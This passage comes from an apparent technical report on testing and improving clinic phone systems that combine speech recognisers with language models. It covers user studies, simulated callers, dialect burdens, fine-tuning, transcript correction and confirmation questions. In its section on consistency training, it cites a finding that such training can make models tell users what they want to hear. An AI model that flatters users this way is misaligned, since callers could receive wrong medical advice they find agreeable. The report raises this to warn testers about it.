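Participants did much worse than the models did alone. In each chatbot group, no more than 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies that somewhat under half of its responses named one. About 43% of all responses gave the right next step, compared with 20% for guessing, and the chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group on this measure.

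The gap between models and participants is probably smaller than the figures for conditions suggest. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model asked for every relevant condition may well have named more. Models and participants could each choose only one next step, so that comparison is fairer. The models chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average and participants 43%, a gap of about 13 percentage points. Even if participants had passed on every detail and followed the models' advice exactly, they would have chosen the wrong next step more than 40% of the time.

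### The account, the model and the reading

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*.

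The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model's first suggestions were correct, but it added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it based its answer on one unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended an incomplete US phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

The largest loss came after the model had given its answer. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one in at most 34.5% of their responses. Participants weren't entirely to blame, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34.0% of which were correct, and gave little help in telling the good suggestions from the bad. Of the conditions that participants named, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.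 Two participants seem to have judged the advice as they would a person's, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

### Two accounts of a dangerous headache

In the study's best-known example, two participants used GPT-4o with the same scenario, bleeding around the brain. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), one reported a "terrible" headache, and the chatbot told them to lie down in a dark room. The other reported the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital. Both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light.

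The two conversations differed in content as well as wording. Bean and colleagues note that only the participant sent to hospital said that the headache had come on suddenly. Sudden onset is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding, so the other participant's message lacked a critical fact. News reports presented the difference as a matter of wording, with CNA quoting Bean as saying, "Very, very small words make very big differences."

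The chatbot's advice to the first participant was still dangerous. A terrible headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be a sign of meningitis, and a doctor would have asked how the headache began. Chance may have contributed too, since each conversation took place only once. To separate these causes, a tester could send the first message several times, then send it several more times with "suddenly" added, and finally send the original with only "terrible" changed to "worst ever".

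### Have newer models closed the gap?

Participants used the chatbots between August and October 2024. In an article carried by CNA, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had since phased out the model in the study and that its current models answer health questions much better. According to OpenAI's data, they are also about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. That could help when people leave out details, but it is little evidence that they understand the answers.

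One of the study's co-authors, a GP, replied in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems for triage suggest the same problems remain. At least one such study included no users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians to test the health product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 52% of the emergencies, the product recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. This is a serious fault in the model's judgement of urgency, but it isn't evidence of how well people and the model communicate.

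According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that people are meant to ask the product follow-up questions and add context as they go, and that a single response to a prepared case does not reflect normal use. This is a fair criticism of the test, and also a good reason to test the product with real users, because its safety in normal use depends partly on what they ask and add.

The largest later study with real users suggests that it helps when the system asks the questions. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States who discussed their own symptoms with a Google system between June 2025 and April 2026. They randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of the system. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four either interviewed the user before settling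 on a diagnosis or kept asking questions while updating a list of possible diagnoses.

For participants who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether the system had listed it among its five most likely diagnoses. All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the user-led one, with accuracy about 28% higher on average. The list included the clinician's diagnosis 77.5% of the time when the system asked the standard questions that doctors learn and 72.1% when the model chose its own questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

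These figures are not comparable with the Oxford results because Breda and colleagues scored the system's list, not what users concluded from it or did next. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some may have known it before they started, which would have made their symptoms easier to describe. Google's researchers were also evaluating their own company's system.

Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a smaller study in a clinic. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one under the safety rules set beforehand, though they stepped in to correct or supplement up to six. The study took place at a single hospital and had no comparison group. With only 98 patients, it could easily have missed a rare but dangerous failure.

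Apparently, no one has yet published a repeat of the Oxford comparison with 2026 models. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a similar design, in which people use either DeepSeek or a search engine to judge common illnesses. The evidence so far suggests that systems can get fuller accounts from users by asking better questions, but it is unknown whether users also make better decisions.

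### Simulated users

User trials are slow and expensive, so many developers have a second language model play the user. Bean and colleagues also ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, using the same scenarios and chatbots. The simulated patients did much better than the real participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right next step 57.3% of the time.

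The simulated patients were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, either all ten chose the right next step or all ten chose a wrong one. Their scores barely helped predict which scenarios real people would find hard. When the simulated patients' score on the next step was 10 points higher, real participants' score was only about 2 to 3 points higher. Their scores for naming conditions showed no relationship to real participants' scores.

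*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 451 people and 31 simulators brought the same 165 airline and shopping problems to one customer service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

Much of the difference probably comes from the information the simulated customers volunteered. A simulator might give a name, email address, order number and date in its first message, while a real customer might ask for help with "a return under Sarah". Very short messages made up 29% of people's turns but 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, while people were polite in 15% of theirs.

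Making a user simulator more realistic is hard. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some habits became more lifelike, but the model's overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reports a large gap between real and simulated users for 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

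Training a simulator on real conversations may help. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, cites work by Tarek Naous and colleagues in which simulators trained this way made assistants look substantially worse. But a lower score doesn't prove that the simulator is realistic. In the customer service study, the agent succeeded less often with each of the four specially trained simulators than with people, and Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to the simulators' trouble following the instructions for their role. One sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

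The survey also cites a finding by Preethi Seshadri and colleagues that simulators imitate some demographic and dialect groups less accurately than others. A clinic therefore cannot assume that a simulated speaker of a dialect will behave like a real one.

Simulated callers are still useful for finding faults cheaply. A system that fails with a polite caller who supplies every detail will probably fail with real callers too, but success with such a caller is much weaker evidence that the system will work with real ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the conclusions hold.

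### What people do when a system mishears them

Users also change how they speak when a system fails, which affects what a test can detect. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 regular users of voice technology who spoke underrepresented dialects, including Black participants in Atlanta, French Creole speakers on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean Hispanic participants in Miami Beach and Native American participants in Tucson. The table shows what they did when a recogniser failed. The Atlanta questionnaire did not list some of these options, so the rows for those options cover 129 people.

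| Response | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Repeat what they said | 82.8% |
| Speak louder | 72.9% (without Atlanta) |
| Slow down | 71.3% (without Atlanta) |
| Do the task by hand | 69.0% (without Atlanta) |
| Change words or phrases | 59.7% (without Atlanta) |
| Stop using the technology | 49.8% |
| Imitate the voice assistant | 26.5% |
| Ask another person to do it | 21.9% |

One Gulf Coast participant described putting on a "white voice" for Siri. Many participants blamed themselves, even when they knew the developers had not considered people like them. One in Atlanta said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." Word error rate does not measure this effort or distress.

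The survey had no comparison group of standard English speakers, who also have to repeat themselves to machines, so it cannot show how much heavier the burden is for the speakers it studied. The researchers recruited through advertisements, community groups and personal contacts, which may have attracted people with bad experiences. The figure for giving up is also ambiguous. All the participants still used voice technology regularly, so many who ticked "stop using" may have meant that they gave up on one product or one attempt.

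A clinic that judges its phone system only by completed calls could badly overestimate how well it works. As a made-up example, suppose 100 people call, 20 hang up because the system keeps mishearing them, and it records the facts correctly for 72 of the other 80. The system is right in 90% of completed calls but for only 72% of all callers. If most of the 20 speak the same dialect, the records of completed calls will contain few of the system's errors with that dialect, and it may appear to work well for those speakers.

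### A protocol for a clinic

The clinic should recruit people who resemble its callers, including older patients, carers, people with speech disorders and speakers of the local dialects and accents. An online panel alone will probably miss some of them. Liang and Wassink also put up notices in churches, laundromats and grocery shops. The clinic should pay participants and tell them it is testing the system, not their speech.

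Each participant should get a situation and a goal, but no script. If the instructions include "You stopped taking warfarin on Tuesday", many people will read that out. It is better to give them a tablet box, a calendar with the missed days marked and some irrelevant details, and ask them to ring as they would from home. Bean and colleagues first ran three small pilots and changed their instructions as a result, and it is worth doing the same. Some participants should use the clinic's existing phone service instead, because its staff may make some of the same mistakes as the new system.

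For each call, the tester should keep the audio, the transcript, the system's questions and replies, and the final record. They should also count repetitions and note who gave up or asked for help. Straight after the call, before revealing any mistakes, the tester should ask participants what they think the system recorded and what they would do next. The tester should check the record even when participants are satisfied, because a caller usually cannot see whether the system has saved the wrong drug. In the customer service study, people judged 70.6% of the conversations that had failed the automatic check to be successful, though some of those judgements may have been fair because the check was strict.

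The tester then follows each critical fact from the situation to the participant's final understanding and marks the first point where it is missing or wrong.

| First point where the fact is missing or wrong | Invented example | Where to look for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| What the participant said | Never mentions the day | The participant's account and the system's questions |
| Transcript | "Stopped" becomes "started" | Speech recogniser |
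| Record or reply | The transcript has "stopped" but the record has "started" | Language model |
| What the participant understood | Thinks that an urgent call can wait until Monday | The wording of the reply and the participant's reading of it |

Whoever marks a fact as missing also needs to mark whether the system asked about it. If the system clearly asked which day the caller stopped and the caller gave the wrong day, a better language model might not have helped. If the system never asked, the clinic can change its questions.

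To check the diagnosis, the tester corrects the input at one stage and runs the later stages again several times. If the language model produces the right record whenever it receives a corrected transcript, the recogniser was the problem. If the model still fails when given all the facts of the situation, more information from the caller would not have prevented the error.

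## Changing the training or the input to reduce errors

Once a tester knows which stage loses the caller's facts, the clinic or its supplier can try to repair that stage by training the recogniser on voices like the callers', correcting its transcripts, changing what the language model reads, or retraining the language model. Each of these changes can introduce new errors, so the tester has to run the same tests again afterwards.

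### Training a recogniser on local speech

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished network on a smaller set of examples. For a speech recogniser, the examples are recordings of the kind of people it will serve, with correct transcripts.

Madden, Stone and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Speech Recognition for Jamaican Patois Music Transcription*, gave Whisper speech recognition models extra training on songs in Patois, the creole that most Jamaicans speak. Their dataset had 5,110 half-minute clips, about 42.6 hours in all, with transcripts written by hand. Whisper Large had a word error rate of 89% without extra training, while the smaller Whisper Medium had a rate of 30% after training on 40 hours of the songs.

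A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is a poor guide to results on a phone line. The two figures come from different models, the speech is sung over music, and some of the improvement may come from the model learning how the transcribers spelled Patois.

Madden and colleagues trained four sizes of Whisper on 20, 35 and 40 hours and fitted a formula to the 12 results:

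WER = 158.06 × M^−0.255 × D^−0.269

Here WER is the word error rate as a fraction (0.30 for 30%), M is the number of model parameters, and D is the number of hours of training audio. Doubling the audio cuts the error rate by about 17% (2^−0.269 ≈ 0.83), and doubling the size of the model cuts it by about 16% (2^−0.255 ≈ 0.84).

The returns from adding audio shrink fast. According to the formula, halving the error rate takes about 13 times as much audio, so lowering Whisper Medium's error rate from 30% to 15% would require increasing the audio from 40 hours to more than 500.

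The formula also assumes that every model benefits equally from more audio, and the results suggest otherwise.

| Model | Error rate after 20 hours | After 40 hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Tiny | 79% | 70% | 11% |
| Whisper Base | 69% | 58% | 16% |
| Whisper Small | 51% | 41% | 20% |
| Whisper Medium | 40% | 30% | 25% |

Larger models gained more from the second 20 hours. A clinic with a large recogniser might therefore do better than the formula predicts, though 12 results over such a narrow range of hours are weak evidence for any extrapolation.

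Galbraith, Sutherland and Morgan (2025), in *TRIDENT*, relied on this formula when they designed a system for emergency calls in the Caribbean. They chose Whisper Medium over Whisper Large partly because, in their reading, the formula favours more data over a bigger model. The two exponents are too close to support that. (Their other reason, that the smaller model runs more easily on a cheap computer during a power cut, is a good one.)

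Their warning about fine-tuning is more persuasive. People under acute stress tend to slip from standard English towards creole, and emergency calls are noisy. The broadcast recordings that Galbraith and colleagues planned to train on would contain little such speech or noise. They have not yet tested the design on real calls.

Other evidence suggests that the training recordings should match the situation as well as the accent. *PAREDA* (2026) tested Whisper on discussions of language research among speakers with various accents. Whisper Medium's error rate was 13.5% without extra training. Training on GLOBE, another collection of accented English, raised it to 15.8%. Further training on discussions like those in the test lowered it to 4.5%, and the other three sizes of Whisper followed the same pattern. Some of that gain must come from learning the researchers' vocabulary, but a model could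 learn a clinic's vocabulary from matching recordings in the same way.

In *PAREDA*, the two smallest models generally did worse when trained separately on each accent than when trained on all the accents together. The smallest model's error rate for Indian speakers was 11.9% after mixed training and 12.6% after training on Indian speakers alone. This may be entirely because the mixed set was larger. A clinic with few recordings should probably pool them across accents.

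With very few recordings, fine-tuning may not help. *Whisper-Based Speech Transcription from Videos Across Multiple Languages for Cross-Cultural Understanding* (2026) fine-tuned Whisper on ten hours or less of recordings in each of seven languages. The first attempt raised the error rate above Whisper's original 29.7%. Better training settings lowered it to 26.0%, but the improvement did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance.

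### What fine-tuning can damage

Training a recogniser on new speech changes parameters it also uses for speech it already handled well. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy catastrophic forgetting.

*Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) shows the trade-off between learning a new language and retaining an old one. When the researchers trained only the decoder, the model got 34.7% of characters wrong in Lelepa, a language of Vanuatu, and 18.3% of words wrong in English. When they trained only the encoder, the Lelepa error rate was lower, at 29.9%, but the English rate was higher, at 31.3%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones, still caused some forgetting, though less than retraining the whole model.

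Newer methods may nearly eliminate forgetting. *Unified Gradient Projection* (2026) reports average forgetting of only 0.04% with its method on Whisper large-v3, compared with 89.8% for ordinary fine-tuning on Whisper medium. The two figures come from different models, so the method accounts for only part of the difference. A simpler precaution is to mix recordings of the clinic's other callers into the new training data. Either way, the tester should check the error rate for every group of callers, including those the old recogniser handled well.

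Fine-tuning can also make a speech recogniser output words that nobody said. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) used training clips in which speech typically began 0.04 seconds in. The test clips began with an average of 1.92 seconds of silence, which the fine-tuned model filled with common phrases from its training, such as "Ich habe" ("I have"). For silent audio, the original Whisper put the probability of no speech at over 90%, but the fine-tuned model put it at 8.8%.

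Shortening the opening silence to 0.3 seconds removed seven of the eight inventions of this kind and lowered the word error rate from 30.5% to 27.3%. The new model produced no inventions in 5,750 clips when it was trained to imitate the original's outputs as well as the correct transcripts. This training suits a phone line better than shortening the opening silence, because callers also pause in the middle of a call. The clinic should also leave some pauses in its training clips.

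Fine-tuning makes sense when the recogniser is clearly the stage at fault and the clinic can collect at least tens of hours of transcribed calls, with callers' consent. The recogniser must also allow retraining, which many commercial services don't. Before paying for fine-tuning, the clinic should try recognisers already trained on similar speakers. On African-accented English, one such system made far fewer errors with names than general-purpose ones.

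### Correcting the transcript

It takes fewer resources to leave the recogniser unchanged and instruct a language model to fix likely mistakes in its transcript. This works with any recogniser. But the language model usually receives no audio, so it can only estimate which words are plausible.

Adedeji, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *The Multicultural Medical Assistant*, used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to correct speech recognisers' transcripts of 191 simulated consultations from Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gemini was also one of the recognisers. The table shows word error rates before and after correction.

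| Recogniser | Nigeria | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 27.4% → 23.9% | 18.4% → 12.2% | 14.3% → 8.5% |
| Nvidia Canary | 24.2% → 21.0% | 20.7% → 15.3% | 14.9% → 9.8% |
| Soniox | 17.5% → 16.3% | 12.1% → 11.7% | 8.1% → 8.3% |
| Amazon Transcribe Medical | 14.2% → 18.2% | 10.0% → 12.1% | 6.3% → 7.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.2% → 12.9% | 9.3% → 10.4% | 6.2% → 9.8% |

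Correction helped the weaker recognisers and harmed the stronger ones. A little arithmetic explains why. Suppose a recogniser gets a share e of the words wrong, and the corrector repairs a share r of those but spoils a share d of the words that were right. Ignoring inserted words, the new error rate is

e × (1 − r) + (1 − e) × d

With invented values of r = 30% and d = 4%, a recogniser with an error rate of 25% improves to 20.5%, while one with a rate of 10% gets slightly worse, at 10.6%, because it leaves fewer mistakes to repair and more correct words to spoil. A good recogniser's remaining mistakes are probably also harder to detect from the text. These effects may explain why GPT-4o could recover the accuracy that Whisper lost with non-native speakers in *Accents Still Confuse AI*. A clinic with a better recogniser might not see the same result.

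The overall error rate can also fall without a similar improvement on the important words. On the Nigerian consultations, correction by Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered Whisper's overall error rate from 19.3% to 18.3%, but the error rate for medical terms rose slightly, from 19.5% to 20.0%. Azure's overall error rate fell by much more, but its medical terms barely improved, and nearly half of them were still wrong.

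Adedeji and colleagues examined Gemini's changes to Canary's transcripts. Gemini was good at repairing small misspellings, such as "fexifenadine" for the allergy drug fexofenadine. It also removed 44 cases where one drug name had replaced another, but inserted 12 more drug names that didn't belong. It had trouble when the recogniser confused two real drugs, such as metformin and warfarin, because either may fit the sentence. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may introduce fewer errors.

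Some wrong corrections reverse a fact. In a small study of Korean-English medical lectures, *AI_LectureNote* (2026), a language model changed the prevention of hypokalemia (too little potassium) to the prevention of hyperkalemia (too much). It also added ibuprofen, which the lecturer hadn't mentioned, to a passage on drugs that damage hearing. In a lecture on anthrax, however, it restored "inhalation" where the recogniser had written "annihilation".

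*Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026) warns that the average word error rate hides the errors that a corrector introduces into correct text. Testers should therefore count the words it fixes and the words it breaks separately, and do the same for critical facts.

A dictionary is more predictable. *Dictionary-Augmented Large Language Model Postprocessing for Bilingual Code-Switched Medical Speech Recognition* (Oh, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2026) combines one with a language model. Korean nurses mix English medical terms into Korean sentences, and OpenAI's speech recogniser often spelled those terms in Korean letters. The researchers listed 1,070 such spellings with their English equivalents. A program replaced every match, and then a language model tidied the result.

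| Text tested | Recogniser alone | With Claude Sonnet 4 | With dictionary and Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 23,652 nursing notes | 23.4% | 14.9% | 8.2% |
| The 3,474 notes that name a drug | 32.3% | 16.2% | 8.4% |

The figures are character error rates, the share of characters that were wrong. Processing the whole collection cost about $50 to $75 and needed no retraining. But many of the original errors were the right word in the wrong alphabet, which is much easier to fix than a misheard word. Four nurses read the notes aloud in a quiet room, and the researchers built the dictionary from 1,000 of the same notes used in the test. The researchers think this overlap had little effect, but a new hospital's notes would contain terms missing from the dictionary.

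A dictionary suits errors that recur in the same form, such as a local pronunciation of a drug name that the recogniser always misspells the same way. It doesn't help when the wrong word is also the name of a real drug. Correction by a language model is worth trying if the recogniser is weak and the clinic can't replace it. The clinic should keep the original transcript and have the model flag proposed changes to any drug name, number or "not" instead of making them.

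### Rewriting the patient's account

When the transcript is right but the language model gives a worse answer because of how the patient speaks, the clinic can change the model's input. Singh and colleagues found that models answered medical questions less accurately when a patient told the story, and they compared several ways to change the input. The table averages results across 11 of their 12 models.

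| Method | Accuracy, clinical voice | Accuracy, patients' voices | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 |
| Ignore the patient's way of speaking | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Both instructions | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Rewrite as a clinical case, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |
| Fill in a fixed schema, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |

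Telling the model to ignore the patient's voice removed 14% of the gap, but only because the model did worse on the clinical version, without improving on the patient version. Singh and colleagues tried just one wording of this instruction, so another might work better.

For the rewriting method, the same model first turned the account into a short clinical case. It was told to keep every symptom, number, drug and remedy, to leave out money worries, emotion and metaphor, and to add nothing. It then answered from the rewritten case without seeing the original. This halved the gap and raised accuracy for the patients' accounts by 3.9 points. Some of the gain came from giving the second step the exam's own question sentence instead of the patient's version. Where the patients' accounts already contained the exam's sentence, rewriting narrowed the gap by 3.3 points rather than 5.6.

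The schema was a fixed form with fields such as symptoms, medications and test results. Using it closed about as much of the gap as rewriting did, but overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower than with rewriting, and also lower than with answering directly. The form had no field for home remedies or exposures, and it kept only 72–73% of the facts in the patients' accounts, compared with 81–84% for the rewrites. A form with better fields might do better, but a clinic's record is also a form, and an entry such as "warfarin, stopped, Tuesday" leaves out most of what the caller said. A model judging the call's urgency should receive the caller's own words too.

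Rewriting has a serious drawback, because models fill gaps with what a clinical case usually contains. In 34% of the rewrites of patients' accounts, the model gave a numerical age that the patient had not stated, and half of those ages were wrong by eight years or more. Models added a vital sign, test result or dose that was not in the account to 29% of the rewrites for the patient worried about money and 19% for the more traditional patient. The rate of invention ranged from 5% of rewrites with Google's Gemma 3 12B to 39% with Mistral's Ministral 8B. The model missing from the table, which had extra medical training, mostly failed to follow the two steps, and its accuracy fell to 10%.

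Singh and colleagues emphasise the narrower gap, but the model's accuracy on patients' cases matters more to the patients. Rewriting the cases and asking the model to reason step by step both gave 58.6% accuracy, but step-by-step reasoning produces no rewrite that somebody could mistake for the patient's own account. A clinic should therefore try step-by-step reasoning first, or a newer model that reasons by default. If a large gap remains, rewriting is worth testing. Combining the two might work better than either alone, though the study didn't test this. Nobody should file the rewrite as the patient's history, and a program can reject any rewrite that contains a number missing from the original.

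### Several wordings of one question

If a model answers correctly under some wordings but not others, another remedy is to use several wordings at once. Faghih and colleagues tested a method they call self-paraphrasing, in which the model writes several paraphrases of the user's question, reads them together with the original, and gives one answer. The table shows the results for some of the models on SimpleQA.

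| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |

Faghih and colleagues report that six of the seven models improved, meaning that their share of correct answers rose. But the share of wrong answers often rose far more. GPT-3.5 stopped declining about 32% of the questions, but its share of correct answers rose by only three points, so roughly nine in ten of the extra answers were wrong. That change would raise its score on a quiz with no penalty for guessing, but would make it less reliable in a clinic. Only GPT-4.1's result looks like a real, if small, improvement.

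Another method is voting, in which the system answers each wording separately and returns the most common answer. Faghih and colleagues report a similar measure in their main results, the most common mark across paraphrases written by GPT-4.1-mini, though they didn't test it as a remedy. Accuracy on this measure ranged from 4.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher than with the original wording alone, and most of the changes were losses.

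A real vote might do somewhat better than Faghih and colleagues' method. Suppose three of eight wordings give the right answer and the other five give five different wrong ones. The right answer wins a vote, but their method counts five wrong marks against three right ones. This advantage disappears when there are only two possible answers, such as "stopped" and "started". Voting then makes the model's usual answer to a question its answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong.

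Both methods add work to every call, and voting over five wordings requires generating five answers. Neither has shown enough benefit to justify using it by default. Disagreement among the answers may be more useful as a warning that the system should check with the caller.

### Training for consistency

A more direct approach is to train the language model to give matching outputs for equivalent wordings. The simplest way, which needs no new training method, is to add more wordings to the training data, each paired with the correct record. Varied wording made a great difference when Allen-Zhu and Li taught a small model invented biographies.

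The alternative is to score the outputs for two wordings of the same input together. Pres and colleagues, for instance, propose adding a term to the loss that penalises a model for giving conflicting outputs. With reinforcement learning, the reward can depend partly on whether the outputs agree.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried the second route. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses, and a program gives each a reward R. The program then works out how far each response is above or below the average of its group:

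advantage = (R − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Usually a group contains several responses to one prompt. Prabhune and colleagues instead grouped responses to two versions of a question, such as one from "a boy" and one from "a girl" asking which colleges to choose for a master's degree in AI. Their reward was

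R = αH + βF, with α + β = 1

where H is the entropy of the response, a measure of how varied its symbols are, and F is higher the closer the two responses are in entropy. The first part is meant to favour informative answers and the second to favour equal treatment.

After training, the average difference in entropy between the male and female versions fell from 0.06 to almost zero for questions about jobs, and from 0.21 to 0.03 for questions about investment. Neither difference was statistically significant before training, so there was little proven inconsistency to remove. The model was also small, with only one billion parameters.

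The larger problem is that the reward is based on entropy, which can be the same for responses that give opposite advice. "Take warfarin, not aspirin" and "Take aspirin, not warfarin" have the same entropy because they contain the same words. The reward also doesn't check whether either response is correct. The study therefore shows that GRPO can reduce a difference that a program can measure, but not that it makes a model's advice more consistent. A clinic would need a reward that compares the recorded facts.

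Consistency inside a network can be just as misleading. *The Matching Principle* (2026) retrained a small Whisper model with a penalty meant to keep its internal activity steady under changes that imitated accents. The penalty cut a measure of instability from 1.10 to 0.38, and the word error rate fell from 23.3% to 14.6%. But ordinary retraining on the same recordings lowered the error rate to 13.9% without changing the instability. Without that comparison, the penalty would have seemed responsible for the whole improvement.

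A consistency term can help most when a clinic has many unchecked calls, since training on correct records already favours agreement. But for unchecked calls, the training includes nothing to show which of two conflicting records is right, and the model can satisfy the term by making both wrong.

### Testing for the side effects

Africa and Mani (2026), cited by Pres and colleagues, found that consistency training can make models more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The finding comes from models that researchers had set up to study the problem, so it shows that the harm is possible, but not that it is common.

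To find out whether a model has become consistently wrong, a tester needs to ask it questions with known answers, each in several wordings, and sort the results into three groups before and after training.

| Results across all wordings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All right | 60 questions | 70 questions |
| Some right, some wrong | 30 questions | 5 questions |
| All wrong | 10 questions | 25 questions |

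Strict accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, and the share of questions with mixed results falls from 30% to 5%. But the share that the model gets wrong in every phrasing rises from 10% to 25%, and those errors are harder to catch because rephrasing the question no longer exposes them. If half of the answers in the mixed group are right, average accuracy also falls, from 75% to 72.5%. The tester should count refusals separately, because a model that sends every caller to a nurse could otherwise pass as consistent.

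The other danger is that the model stops responding to differences that matter, as some image networks did after being trained to ignore small changes. The pairs that Prabhune and colleagues used would carry this risk in a clinic. A person's sex should not change advice about colleges, but pregnancy has to change advice about warfarin, because the drug can harm an unborn baby.

The test for this uses pairs of calls that differ in one important detail, such as "stopped" and "started", "fifteen" and "fifty", or a sentence with and without "not". The score is the share of pairs for which both records are correct. Some pairs should differ in ways that the training data left out, because a model may learn to detect "not" and still miss the negation in "I never took it". If the score falls after training, the developer can add such pairs to the training data and reward the model for recording them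 differently, or give the consistency term less weight.

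## Asking again, confirming and handing over to a person

Some errors will remain however well a clinic trains its system, but during a call the caller is still there to clarify what they meant. The system can ask about a critical fact that is missing or ambiguous, and then read the facts back. If there is still doubt, it can leave a field blank or transfer the call to a nurse. All of this depends on the system detecting that something may be wrong.

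### Asking for a missing fact

The simplest reason to ask a question is an empty field. If a caller says "I stopped taking it Tuesday", the record has no drug name, so the system asks for one. Missing facts also affect advice. *MedClarify* (2026) reports that leaving key information out of medical cases raised models' diagnostic errors by up to 10–15 percentage points, and that a system asking follow-up questions did substantially better.

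*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a way to choose which question to ask. The system lists the situations that fit what the user has said, asks for the fact that best separates them, and drops those that the answer rules out. If a caller says they are "off the blood thinners" and the chart lists both warfarin and apixaban, the system should ask which drug they mean.

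Deciding which ambiguities to ask about is harder, because every needless question takes up the caller's time. *CLARA* (2026) tested this with 120 ambiguous questions about cancer genetics. The ambiguity affected the answer in half of them.

| Method | Important ambiguities missed (of 60) | Needless questions (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging by the language alone | 0 | 60 |
| CLARA | 0 | 13 |
| Trained classifier alone | 1 | 2 |

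With only 60 important ambiguities in the test, CLARA's perfect score is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 6%, so the test can't show that CLARA misses fewer than the classifier. The needless questions would also matter more in practice. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) defines confirmation precision as the share of a system's questions that were necessary, and confirmation recall as the share of necessary questions it asked. CLARA's precision in the test was 82% (60 of 73). If only 50 of a clinic's 1,000 calls contained an important ambiguity, then at the same rates CLARA would ask roughly 206 needless questions, and its precision would fall to 20%. The classifier would ask roughly 32 needless questions.

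When a system transcribes "stopped" as "started", the error leaves no empty field to prompt a question, so the system needs some sign that the transcript itself is doubtful.

### How much a confidence score reveals

Many recognisers give a confidence score based on the probabilities they assigned to the words they wrote. Galbraith and colleagues, in their design for Caribbean emergency calls, calculate one score for a whole utterance:

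confidence = exp((1/N) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, audio))

where N is the number of tokens. This is a kind of average probability per token, and the design treats anything below 0.7 as unreliable.

A sentence's average score can be high even when one word has a low probability. Suppose the recogniser writes "I started taking the warfarin Tuesday", with a probability of 0.55 for "started" and 0.98 for each of the other five words (invented figures, with one token per word). The sentence scores 0.89, well above the threshold, and would fail only if the probability of "started" dropped to about 0.13. A clinic should therefore check the score of each critical word separately.

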